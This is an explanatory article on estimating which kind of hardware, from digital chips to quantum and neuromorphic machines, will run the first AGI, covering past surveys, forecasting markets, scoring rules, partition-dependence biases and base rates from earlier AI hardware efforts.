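# Which Hardware Will Produce AGI: Estimating the Odds and Using Them

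## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Today's AI runs almost entirely on digital chips, the transistor processors found in every ordinary computer. Engineers are also building machines that compute in other physical ways, of which quantum computers are the best known. Most people who have estimated which kind of machine will run the first AGI give digital chips nearly all the probability and quantum computers a few per cent or less.

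One such number came out of a career decision. In March 2022 Pablo Moreno, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as PabloAMC, was finishing a doctorate in quantum algorithms. Moreno was choosing between a well-paid remote job at a quantum computing company and a postdoc in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Moreno described the choice in *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* (2022) and asked the forum's readers for advice.

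Much of the advice depended on whether quantum computing would ever matter to AI. One reader had never met another quantum computing PhD on the forum, and thought that a specialist so rare should spend real time working out how the subject might fit in. Another wanted Moreno to stay in quantum computing, because hardly anyone qualified was asking what a superintelligent AI could do with a quantum computer. A third reasoned that if the quantum work was unlikely to be relevant, the safety job would do more good. Moreno's answer was "I'm 95% sure that QC will not be used in advanced AI", with the further remark that even if it were used, it would probably not matter for safety. One to three hours a month would be enough to keep watch. (In the end Moreno leaned towards the quantum company Xanadu, largely for personal reasons, as *A tough career decision* (2022) explains.)

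The right decision depends on how large the probability is. At 50%, a community with almost no quantum specialists would want Moreno to stay put and would probably want to train a few more. At 5%, a few hours a month looks about right. At one in ten thousand, even that is hard to justify. Anyone who funds AI research, or chooses which part of it to work on, faces a similar calculation.

### The kinds of hardware

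A hardware paradigm is a family of machines that compute in the same physical way. These are the candidates people mention most often, along with one method they tend to list beside them.

- Digital chips compute with ones and zeros, which their transistors hold as high and low voltages. The graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the other accelerators that AI companies buy all belong here.
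- Quantum computers hold information in the quantum states of devices such as superconducting circuits or trapped ions, and compute by making those states interfere.
- Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it, and their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses.
- Analog chips represent a number by a continuous quantity such as a current. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so a grid of adjustable resistors can carry out the multiplications and additions of a neural network layer in one step.
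- Photonic chips use light in place of electric current, either to carry data between processors or to do the arithmetic.
- Thermodynamic chips exploit the random electrical noise that heat produces and that other designs suppress. Their circuits fluctuate in a controlled way and so generate random samples, which some AI methods need in great quantity.
- Living neurons can also compute, after a fashion. Laboratories grow nerve cells on a plate of electrodes, feed them inputs as small electrical pulses and record how they respond.
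- Brain emulation means copying the structure of a particular brain into a simulation detailed enough to behave as that brain does. It is a method, and the simulation needs some hardware to run on, so a forecast about hardware should count whatever machine that turns out to be.

These types of hardware overlap. Many neuromorphic chips are made of ordinary digital transistors in an unusual arrangement. Light can carry both ordinary and quantum information, and PsiQuantum, one of the companies that offered Moreno a job, is building a quantum computer that uses it. A quantum computer also needs digital chips to control it, so a quantum AGI would in practice use both quantum and digital hardware.

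### Qubits, measurement and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a quantum device whose state combines the two, and a pair of numbers called amplitudes describes the combination. The square of an amplitude's size gives the probability of the matching result. If the amplitude is 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, a measurement gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. Afterwards the qubit is in whichever state the measurement gave, and the original amplitudes are gone.

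Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel each other. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations that makes routes to wrong answers mostly cancel while routes to right answers reinforce each other.

A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 300 qubits that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But measuring 300 qubits yields only 300 ordinary bits, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and pick the best. Recovering the amplitudes would require preparing and measuring the same state many times, and the number of repetitions generally grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A quantum computer therefore beats a digital one only on problems for which somebody has found a way to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

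Some safety researchers hope to supervise an AI by inspecting its internal state as it runs. On a quantum computer, that inspection would be a measurement and would disturb the computation, so an overseer could freely read only the inputs and outputs.

Qubits are also fragile. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals all disturb them. A good device today makes an error about once in a thousand operations, but the algorithms that people hope will outdo digital chips on useful problems often need millions or billions of operations in a row.

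The simplest way to protect ordinary bits from errors is to store three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability 0.001, the vote fails only when at least two flip, which happens about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²). This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied, and measuring the qubits to take a vote would destroy the state they hold. Engineers instead spread the state of one qubit over a group of linked qubits, so that no single qubit holds the information. They then measure only certain relations between the qubits, such as whether two neighbours agree. The results show where an error has probably occurred without revealing the stored state. A digital computer works out the correction, and the cycle repeats throughout the computation.

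Each device in the group is a physical qubit, and together they store one logical qubit, which is reliable enough to compute with. The number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit depends on the design and the quality of the devices. For long computations, the most thoroughly studied designs need hundreds or more than a thousand, though newer designs aim to use far fewer. All of them need devices with an error rate below a certain threshold. Above it, adding qubits adds errors faster than the checks remove them. A machine reported to have 1,000 qubits usually has 1,000 physical qubits, which might provide only one or two logical qubits good enough for a long calculation.

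### Credence, calibration and scores

Moreno's 95% is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. Other people can disagree with a credence, but a single outcome seldom shows that it was wrong, because things with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

We can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred claims a 5% chance, about five should come true. The first AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can build up a record on that question. Evidence of a forecaster's calibration has to come from other questions, preferably ones about technology whose answers are already known.

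Good calibration alone is a low bar. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone when to take an umbrella. Scoring rules reward calibration and also reward moving away from the average in the right direction. Take, purely for illustration, a forecaster who gives 5% to the claim that the first AGI will run on a quantum computer, and suppose that it runs on digital chips. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it does not:

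(0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what did happen:

−ln(0.95) ≈ 0.051

Lower scores are better under both rules. Under either rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, rather than shading it up or down for effect.

The two rules treat small probabilities quite differently, and nearly all the disagreement about quantum computers and AGI is over small probabilities. Compare the 5% forecaster with one who says 1%:

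| Forecast | Brier, claim false | Brier, claim true | Log, claim false | Log, claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.61 |

Suppose that claims of this sort come true one time in twenty. Someone who always says 1% will then average a Brier score only about 3% worse than someone who always says 5%, but a logarithmic score about 21% worse. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong.

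A Brier score means little until other people have answered the same questions, because anyone can score 0.0025 by giving 5% to something that was never likely and then doesn't happen. Forecasters' scores in practice are much worse than that. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions, and a median of 0.111 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, on a different set of questions. But both figures include many questions on which the answer was in real doubt.

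### What counts as AGI

People do not yet agree on how to tell when the first AGI has arrived, and they cannot score forecasts about it until they do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", wording that the programmer Simon Willison traces to April 2018. A strict reader would count nursing and plumbing as economically valuable work, and so would not say AGI had arrived until there were capable robots.

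*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", with no economic or physical criteria. It adapts the tests psychologists use on people to measure ten abilities, each worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses that the standard requires parity in every ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

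Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything the human mind can, such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

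Under these and other definitions, the dates for AGI are decades apart. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced that AGI had arrived. They argued that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI was here. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no test is generally accepted. Legg called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

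Forecasters who do write down their criteria still give very different dates. Metaculus has separate questions on when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will arrive. In a 2026 listing, the median forecasts were September 2027 and November 2030, respectively. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* lists the criteria for the weaker question, which include passing a type of Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) and beating three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

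The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* forecast AGI under a much harder standard. The system must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), gives the panel's median as 2050 and contrasts it with the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of "AGI 2027", which does not define AGI.

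These gaps matter a great deal for a forecast about hardware. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, digital chips had already produced AGI by 2023. The median date on the weaker Metaculus question is nine months away, too soon for any rival hardware to be ready. Under the panel's standard and median date, quantum computers and the other candidates have more than twenty years to catch up. Someone could multiply their credence in a quantum AGI several times over by changing the definition, without learning anything new about quantum computers.

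## What past estimates were about, and how to word a new one

The phrase "runs on a quantum computer" is as open to interpretation as "AGI". Since 2009 people have asked at least four questions about quantum computers and AGI, often in nearly the same words:

- Is a quantum computer necessary, because digital chips alone could never do the job in a useful time?
- Will the first AGI use a quantum computer for anything?
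- Will a quantum computer do most of the first AGI's computing?
- Will quantum computers change the date when AGI arrives?

The same person can reasonably give 1% to the first question and 30% to the second. Few published estimates make clear which question they answer.

### The early question: is a quantum computer necessary?

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference of researchers who wanted to build AGI, held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven worked in universities, six of them as PhD students, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research. Most of the questions were about dates, funding and software, but one was about whether AGI would require quantum computing or hypercomputing.

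Hypercomputing means calculating things that no ordinary computer could calculate even with unlimited time and memory. Quantum computers can't do that, because a digital computer can simulate any quantum computer, though the simulation may take exponentially longer. So AGI could require a quantum computer only if digital chips were far too slow, whereas it would require a hypercomputer if digital chips couldn't do the calculation at all. A participant who answered yes to the combined question could have meant either.

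The highlights that Goertzel and colleagues published omit this question and concentrate on dates and the participants' preference for combining several software approaches. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), explains that the questionnaire was adapted from earlier ones, chiefly one that collected climate scientists' judgments about aerosols. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will come. That optimism could also affect their views on hardware, since anyone who expects AGI soon has a reason to think existing machines are good enough.

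In a message to a mailing list for AGI researchers, Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the survey, was enthusiastic about several ways of combining quantum computing with AI but doubted that the first human-level AGI would need any of them. He thought the first digital AGIs might themselves make the breakthroughs needed to combine the two.

Two more surveys came close to the subject. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 forms at an Oxford conference in January 2011. One question asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. One respondent's list began with a 1,024-bit quantum computer cheap enough for researchers to use. That respondent may have thought AGI would run on such a machine, or only that a world able to build one would be close to AGI.

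*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 responses from 2012 and 2013 to a question about which approaches might contribute most to an AI able to do most human jobs. People could choose any number of approaches. Of the respondents, 37.3% chose "faster computing hardware" and 32.5% chose methods that nobody yet knows. Someone with high hopes for quantum computers could have chosen either or both.

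The question of necessity came up again in 2013, in a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* The poster was writing an article about robots and jobs and wanted to find an academic who held this view. Until then, only interested amateurs had suggested it. The poster didn't believe it, and neither did most of the people who replied.

Their main argument was that the brain, the one working example of general intelligence, shows no sign of computing with quantum states. One reader pointed out that nerve signals are currents of ions in warm liquid, where quantum states break down far too quickly to be useful. Another objected that the same reasoning would imply that birds can't navigate by a quantum effect, though biologists think some do. Others answered that a bird's magnetic sense feeds into its nerves but isn't made of them, and that using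 a quantum effect is different from computing with one. A laptop's transistors, for example, also depend on quantum effects, but the laptop is not a quantum computer.

The poster also gave the best case for the other side, which is that a sufficiently faithful copy of a brain might need quantum hardware, because simulating chemistry exactly on a digital computer becomes exponentially harder as the number of atoms grows. But the poster expected a cruder simulation to work well enough. The philosopher David Pearce, who joined the thread, thought that brains use quantum states to bind separate sensations into a single experience, and that digital computers will never have unified minds. He proposed testing this by measuring the brain over less than a trillionth of a second, which he said should reveal orderly quantum states where critics expect noise. That would be a remarkable discovery, but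 it would mainly be about consciousness. As another reader said, consciousness could depend on quantum effects even if intelligence did not.

In 2014 an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* took up the fourth question, about timing, when it discussed whether useful quantum computers would affect the development of AI if they became common. One member expected at best a quadratic speedup on most machine-learning tasks, so that a job of N² steps would take about N. That member therefore expected digital chips to stay ahead for a long time, and quantum computers to overtake them only after digital progress had slowed. Another member had run programs on a machine made by D-Wave, which sells a specialised type of quantum computer. This member thought a general-purpose quantum computer able to break common codes was probably more than fifty years away, and that human-level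 AI would arrive first, by about 2064, after which quantum computers might matter a great deal. A third member expected prototypes around 2024 and wide use by 2034. The second and third members disagreed mostly about how fast engineers would make progress, and neither had much evidence on that.

### Estimates since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Could a quantum leap someday aid ethical AI?*, published in 2021, asked a large group of technology experts how likely quantum computing was to help create ethical AI within ten years. Some of them answered about the technology. David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, saw almost no chance that quantum computers would help with complex machine-learning problems. Glenn Edens, a former vice president of the research company PARC, thought they would arrive too late for the first wave of commercial AI but might have an effect in ten to twenty years. Charlie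 Kaufman, a security architect at Dell EMC, distinguished whether AI would use quantum computers from whether it needs them, which others had treated as one question. He thought AI might well use them if somebody built them for physics and chemistry, but that it doesn't need them.

Many others said "unlikely" because they thought ethics was not a computing problem. One of them, Micah Altman of MIT, added that even if quantum computing somehow brought about a self-aware general AI, the ethical problem would only become more urgent. So someone could answer "unlikely" without ruling out that quantum computers would produce AGI.

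The first specialist estimate is Moreno's, from 2022, of a 5% chance that advanced AI would use quantum computing. Moreno's main reason, given elsewhere in *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, was that a quadratic speedup does not justify using a quantum computer once error correction slows it by about ten orders of magnitude. Moreno expected quantum computers to do very well at simulating molecules and materials, but did not regard that as AI.

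A much higher number comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where a user posted the question *Quantum-enhanced machine learning by 2040?* in February 2022. Late in 2025, the forecast of the question's 97 participants stood at 60%. This is consistent with Moreno, because a quantum computer could improve some branch of machine learning by 2040, perhaps one that analyses data from quantum experiments, without playing any part in an AGI.

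The forecast most directly about hardware is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer* had 19 traders in December 2025. The prices were 70% for a classical computer, 13% for a quantum computer, 15% for "Other", and 1.4% for superintelligence being impossible or very unlikely to be built. In June 2025 it had 18 traders and the same three main prices, so six months of news about AI and quantum computing had hardly moved it. The market is about superintelligence, which may arrive later than AGI and so give quantum computers more time to develop.

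Several other recent surveys and forecasts sound relevant but do not deal with the kind of hardware an AGI will run on. *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, a 2025 TechSpot report, covers a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely to lead to AGI. They doubted the models, and a better model might run on the same chips. Haiku (2025), in *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?*, asks about the price of the hardware. Thirteen forecasters put the probability at 5%, which matches Moreno's number only by coincidence.

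Better evidence about the near future of quantum computing in AI appeared in 2026. QED-C's *State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* (2026) is a survey of 99 quantum computing companies by their industry association. Chemistry and materials science together made up 48% of the near-term uses that the companies named, and their enthusiasm for AI had cooled. These companies would profit from a quantum AI boom, so their caution deserves some attention. The technology consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that no business will run a large AI workload on quantum hardware by 2028, and expects quantum computing for AI to remain a research activity through 2030. If AGI arrives before then, these forecasts make it very unlikely to run on quantum hardware, but they are much weaker evidence about AGI in 2045.

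### How the questions come apart

The table shows how one forecaster might answer all four questions, using illustrative percentages. They include the 5% used earlier for the claim that the first AGI will run on a quantum computer, which here means that a quantum computer does most of the computing.

| Question | A case where the answer is yes | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | No affordable number of digital chips could do the work in a useful time | 1% |
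| Used at all? | An AGI on digital chips rents a quantum computer to work out how a drug molecule behaves | 30% |
| Most of the computing? | Quantum processors do the bulk of the AGI's learning and reasoning | 5% |
| Changes the date? | A quantum computer finds a material for better digital chips, and AGI arrives two years sooner | 7% |

Some of these answers limit others. If a quantum computer is necessary, the first AGI will use one, so the first number cannot be larger than the second. The third cannot be larger than the second either. The fourth may be larger or smaller than any of the others, because quantum computers could hasten an AGI that never uses them. An AGI could also run mainly on quantum hardware when a digital version would have been ready the same month, in which case quantum computers would not have changed the date.

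Moreno's 5% must be the chance that quantum computing plays a part in the AI's own learning and reasoning, although it is worded as an answer to the second question. When another reader asked what a superintelligence could do with a quantum computer, Moreno replied that it would be very good at chemistry. A capable AI with chemistry to do would presumably rent such a machine, just as chemists would, so the literal chance that advanced AI uses quantum computing would be well above 5%. Moreno didn't specify how big a part quantum computing would have to play, so a quantum chip that did a hundredth of the work might or might not count.

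Nearly everyone, including Goertzel, Kaufman and the LessWrong poster, says that AGI doesn't need a quantum computer. An exception is the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who thought that digital chips would run out of room to improve. Even if AGI doesn't need a quantum computer, it could still run on one, just as most large aeroplanes have jet engines although aeroplanes can fly without them.

The Manifold traders ran into the same difficulty. One of them, TomPotter, asked which option covered a machine that was partly quantum and partly classical. The market's creator replied that it belonged under "Other", with DNA computers and neuromorphic chips. TomPotter said this put much more weight on "Other", and also expected some use of quantum hardware for one or two algorithms that would benefit from it, even if classical machines did nearly everything else. Another trader objected that the "Quantum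 Computer" option, then priced at 34%, had no chance because quantum computers are not general-purpose machines. TomPotter thought this was probably right if the option required classical machines to do none of the work, and suggested counting any system in which quantum hardware did a significant share. The creator could no longer change the options, so edited the title and description instead.

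This dispute makes the 13% almost impossible to interpret. Every quantum computer needs digital chips to run it, so a realistic quantum superintelligence is a hybrid. The creator's ruling counts hybrids as "Other", so traders who followed it should have put almost nothing on "Quantum Computer", while those who ignored it were betting on a different event. The chance these 19 people gave to a mostly quantum superintelligence might be anywhere from near zero to 28%, the combined price of "Quantum Computer" and "Other".

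The definition of "classical" also has a gap. It covers GPUs and computers with the von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a shared memory. But Google trains and runs its models on TPUs, which are laid out differently. A strict judge could rule that a superintelligence running on TPUs was "Other", and people who had bet on ordinary digital chips would lose.

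### How the list of options changes the answer

Even when a question is clear, the probabilities people give can depend on the answers they have to choose from. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen found that people's probabilities tend towards equal shares for each option listed. They attributed this to people starting with the same probability for every option and then adjusting too little for what they know. They called the effect partition dependence because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up.

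The wording of a question can have the same effect even when no list is written down. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeats a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, explains this with a question about the weather. People who think about whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week have two cases in mind and start from 1/2, while people who think about which day will be the hottest have seven and start from 1/7. Similarly, people asked "Will the first AGI run on a quantum computer?" would tend to start from 50%, and people asked "Which of these eight kinds of hardware will the first AGI run on?" would tend to start from 12.5%.

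A simple formula shows how much this could matter. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and an equal share of the list. With *n* options, that gives

P = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)*s*

where *s* is the probability that the person's evidence supports and λ, between 0 and 1, is the pull of the equal share. Take someone whose evidence supports 2% for a quantum AGI, and suppose that λ is 0.2. Both numbers are illustrations.

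| Options on the list | Equal share | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (quantum or not) | 50% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 4.1% |

The person knows the same things in every row, yet the first answer is nearly three times the last. The bias is large here because a few per cent is far below any equal share. It would be small for an event with a true probability of about one in two or one in four.

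The surveys and markets on AI contain possible examples. Sandberg and Bostrom asked people whether the first human-level AI would be a close copy of the brain, something inspired by it, or completely artificial. The 32 answers split 8, 12 and 12, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Participants at AGI-09, who had a longer list of methods, strongly favoured one answer. But Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents each circled a single option, so the even split may be disagreement. A Manifold market with four traders, *Which major technology company will make the most significant quantum computing breakthrough*, looks more like a failure to adjust, because seven of its ten options had the same price, 8%. Its traders are very unlikely to have studied Alibaba, Intel and Rigetti and found their chances equal.

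The hardware market doesn't have this problem to the same degree. With four options, an equal share is 25%, but the traders had pushed the option of no superintelligence down to 1.4%. If the formula applied to their prices with the same λ throughout, λ could be no more than about 0.06, and the quantum price would fall only from 13% to about 12% once corrected. The trouble with that 13% lies mostly in the definitions. (A market pools many people's bets, and the formula describes one person's judgment, so this is only a rough check.)

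A second effect comes from how the options are described. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the case for it seems to the person at that moment. The probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

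Here *s* can be any positive number, and only the ratio matters. Splitting a vague description into named parts usually raises its total support, because the names bring to mind possibilities that the description didn't. "Other hardware" is a very vague description. Suppose digital chips have a support of 90, quantum computers 4 and "other" 6. If we replace "other" with photonic chips (4), analog chips (4), neuromorphic chips (3), thermodynamic chips (1), living neurons (1) and anything else (2), the parts add up to 15, and the total rises from 100 to 109.

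| | "Other" as one option | "Other" unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| Digital chips | 90% | 82.6% |
| Quantum computers | 4% | 3.7% |
| Everything else | 6% | 13.8% |

The chance that something other than digital or quantum hardware produces AGI has more than doubled. Anyone who wanted a high probability for quantum computers could get one the same way, by listing superconducting, trapped-ion, neutral-atom and photonic quantum computers separately and giving digital chips a single entry.

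Unpacking is sometimes useful. A forecaster who had never heard of photonic chips learns something from seeing them listed and should raise the total for "other" at least a little. The best remedy is therefore to have forecasters read a full description of every candidate before asking them for probabilities over a short list fixed beforehand, and to publish that list with their answers.

One can correct for the pull of equal shares by asking two similar groups the same question, giving one group two options and the other eight. In the earlier illustration, their answers would be 11.6% and 4.1%. The difference, 7.5 percentage points, must equal λ × (1/2 − 1/8), so λ is 0.2. Putting that back into the formula gives the 2% that the evidence supported. In practice, unpacking would distort the comparison, and small groups would give a noisy result. But two very different answers would still be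 a reason to trust neither. A person working alone can try both versions a few weeks apart.

Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem, even though someone who knows very little can honestly say "between 0% and 20%". *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and these also shifted with the list.

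### A question that judges could settle

A usable question needs an event, a closing date, a threshold for "most of the computing", someone to judge the result, and an option for whatever nobody thought of. The following is one possible version.

> Suppose that by 31 December 2050 an AI system matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities of the 2025 definition by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. Which kind of hardware will account for more than half the cost of the computing that the first such system does during the tests? The possible answers are (a) digital chips, (b) quantum computers, (c) some other single kind, and (d) no single kind. Cost means electricity plus the price of the machines, spread over their working lives. Equipment that controls a machine or corrects its errors counts as part of that machine. A chip engineer, a quantum computing researcher and a specialist in testing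 AI, none with a financial stake in the answer, will decide by majority within a year of the tests. If no system qualifies by the end of 2050, the question is void.

The definition of AGI could be different, as long as everyone who answers uses the same one. Without a closing date, the forecast would have to include an AGI that arrived in 2150, when today's knowledge of chips may help very little.

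Cost is an imperfect measure of computing, but counting operations is worse. Suppose the quantum part of a system performs a million steps that save a digital computer a trillion, while the system's digital chips perform a billion steps of other work. The quantum share is 0.1% if judges count the steps each machine performs, but 99.9% if they count the digital steps needed to do the same work. Both counts are defensible, yet they give opposite answers. Judges can at least add up costs. If the computing costs $10 million, with $7 million spent on GPUs, $2 million on a quantum processor and $1 million on the electronics that serve it, the quantum share is 30% and the answer is (a).

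Cost is an imperfect measure because a very expensive quantum processor could make up more than half the bill while contributing little. A companion question for that case is whether the system would still have passed if its owners had spent the same money on digital chips alone. This is close to Gartner's definition of quantum AI as techniques that must run on quantum hardware to gain a claimed advantage in performance, cost or capability. Two other possible companion questions are whether the system used a quantum computer at all during the tests, and whether quantum computers brought its arrival forward by at least a year. The last would be very hard to judge, because nobody can observe when the system would have arrived without them.

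Hybrids no longer cause a dispute, because the option they belong to depends on the bill, and an even mixture falls under (d). Judges will still need rules for borderline hardware. Any chip that computes by switching transistors between 0 and 1 should count as digital, however unusual its layout, including TPUs and many neuromorphic chips. A quantum computer should mean a machine that computes by changing the amplitudes of qubits, which includes D-Wave's machines. This definition excludes software that borrows ideas from quantum physics but runs on ordinary chips. Gartner calls such software quantum-inspired, though some vendors sell it as quantum AI. A digital AGI that draws random numbers from a quantum device is still digital.

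The question deliberately leaves out the training that produced the system, because a company might train a model on one kind of machine and run it on another, and a quantum computer could be useful for one job but not the other. Anyone interested in training can ask about it separately.

Finally, the question is conditional on AGI arriving by the end of 2050. Suppose the illustrative forecaster gives 5% to option (b) and thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by then. Their probability that the first AGI will arrive by then and be mostly quantum is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%.

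## Starting from the chips AI uses now

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and then adjust it for what is different about the present case.

Digital computers have run nearly all AI since researchers named the field at Dartmouth College in 1956. (The earliest used vacuum tubes instead of chips, but they were still digital.) Based on that record alone, the chance that digital chips will produce AGI would be close to 100%. That estimate is too high, because AI could still move to other hardware first.

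A better rule for runs appears in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, a LessWrong discussion from 2020. One participant, who was estimating when AGI would arrive, assumed that something that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting *T* more. The idea is that we are as likely to be looking at it late in its life as early. In general, the chance that it lasts another *t* years is

P = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

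For digital chips, *T* is 70. If AGI arrives in 2030, the chance that they still dominate is 70/74, or 95%. That chance falls to 83% for 2040 and 74% for 2050. Suppose a forecaster who assumes AGI arrives by 2050 puts 50% of the probability near 2030, 30% near 2040 and 20% near 2050. The weighted average chance that digital chips still dominate when AGI arrives is then 87%.

The answer depends on which run we count. The seventy-year run fits the question better than the GPU run, because a move from GPUs to some other digital chip wouldn't matter here. Researchers have trained the leading neural networks on GPUs only since about 2012, and a run of 14 years has a 37% chance of lasting to 2050.

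### What the leading models run on

The models of 2025 and 2026 were also trained on digital chips. xAI trained Grok 4 on Nvidia's GPUs, Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses both of these as well as Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run known at the time.

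According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had passed the combined computing power of 15 million H100s by January 2026. The H100 is the Nvidia GPU that led the market in 2023. The count covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together, the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

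Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year.

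AI running on these chips has become good enough to change how specialists work. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI. By August the share was 25%, and 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research, according to Epoch AI.

All this makes it hard for another kind of hardware to catch up. Suppose a rival industry took five years to match the computing power of today's quarterly chip sales. If digital sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be about a hundred times larger by then. Growth will probably slow before that, but a rival would still have to be much better than digital chips at something AI needs, or arrive after digital chips had stopped improving.

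### Earlier bets on AI hardware

People have tried to build special hardware for AI before. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that would reason by logic. Its backers hoped for machines that could converse and translate. The engineers built working parallel computers but found almost no market for them, and ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster.

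Lisp machines had a similar history. Lisp was the main programming language of AI, and companies such as Symbolics sold workstations designed to run it. The market collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer, in 1985, went bankrupt after it lost its American military funding.

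Other engineers built chips for neural networks. One chip from 1991 did much of its arithmetic with analog circuits and could read handwritten characters. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) calls such chips promising but short-lived. Every improvement required new custom silicon, and no consumer sales helped cover the cost.

GPUs succeeded in AI although companies designed them for video games and film graphics, which require the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Neural networks require this too, because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does this badly because it must fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

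That makes four failures and one success. A forecaster who started with no view of the success rate and treated these five cases as a random sample could be 90% confident only that the rate is between 6% and 58%. But the sample is far from random, because these are the cases people remember, and Hooker chose most of them to illustrate an argument.

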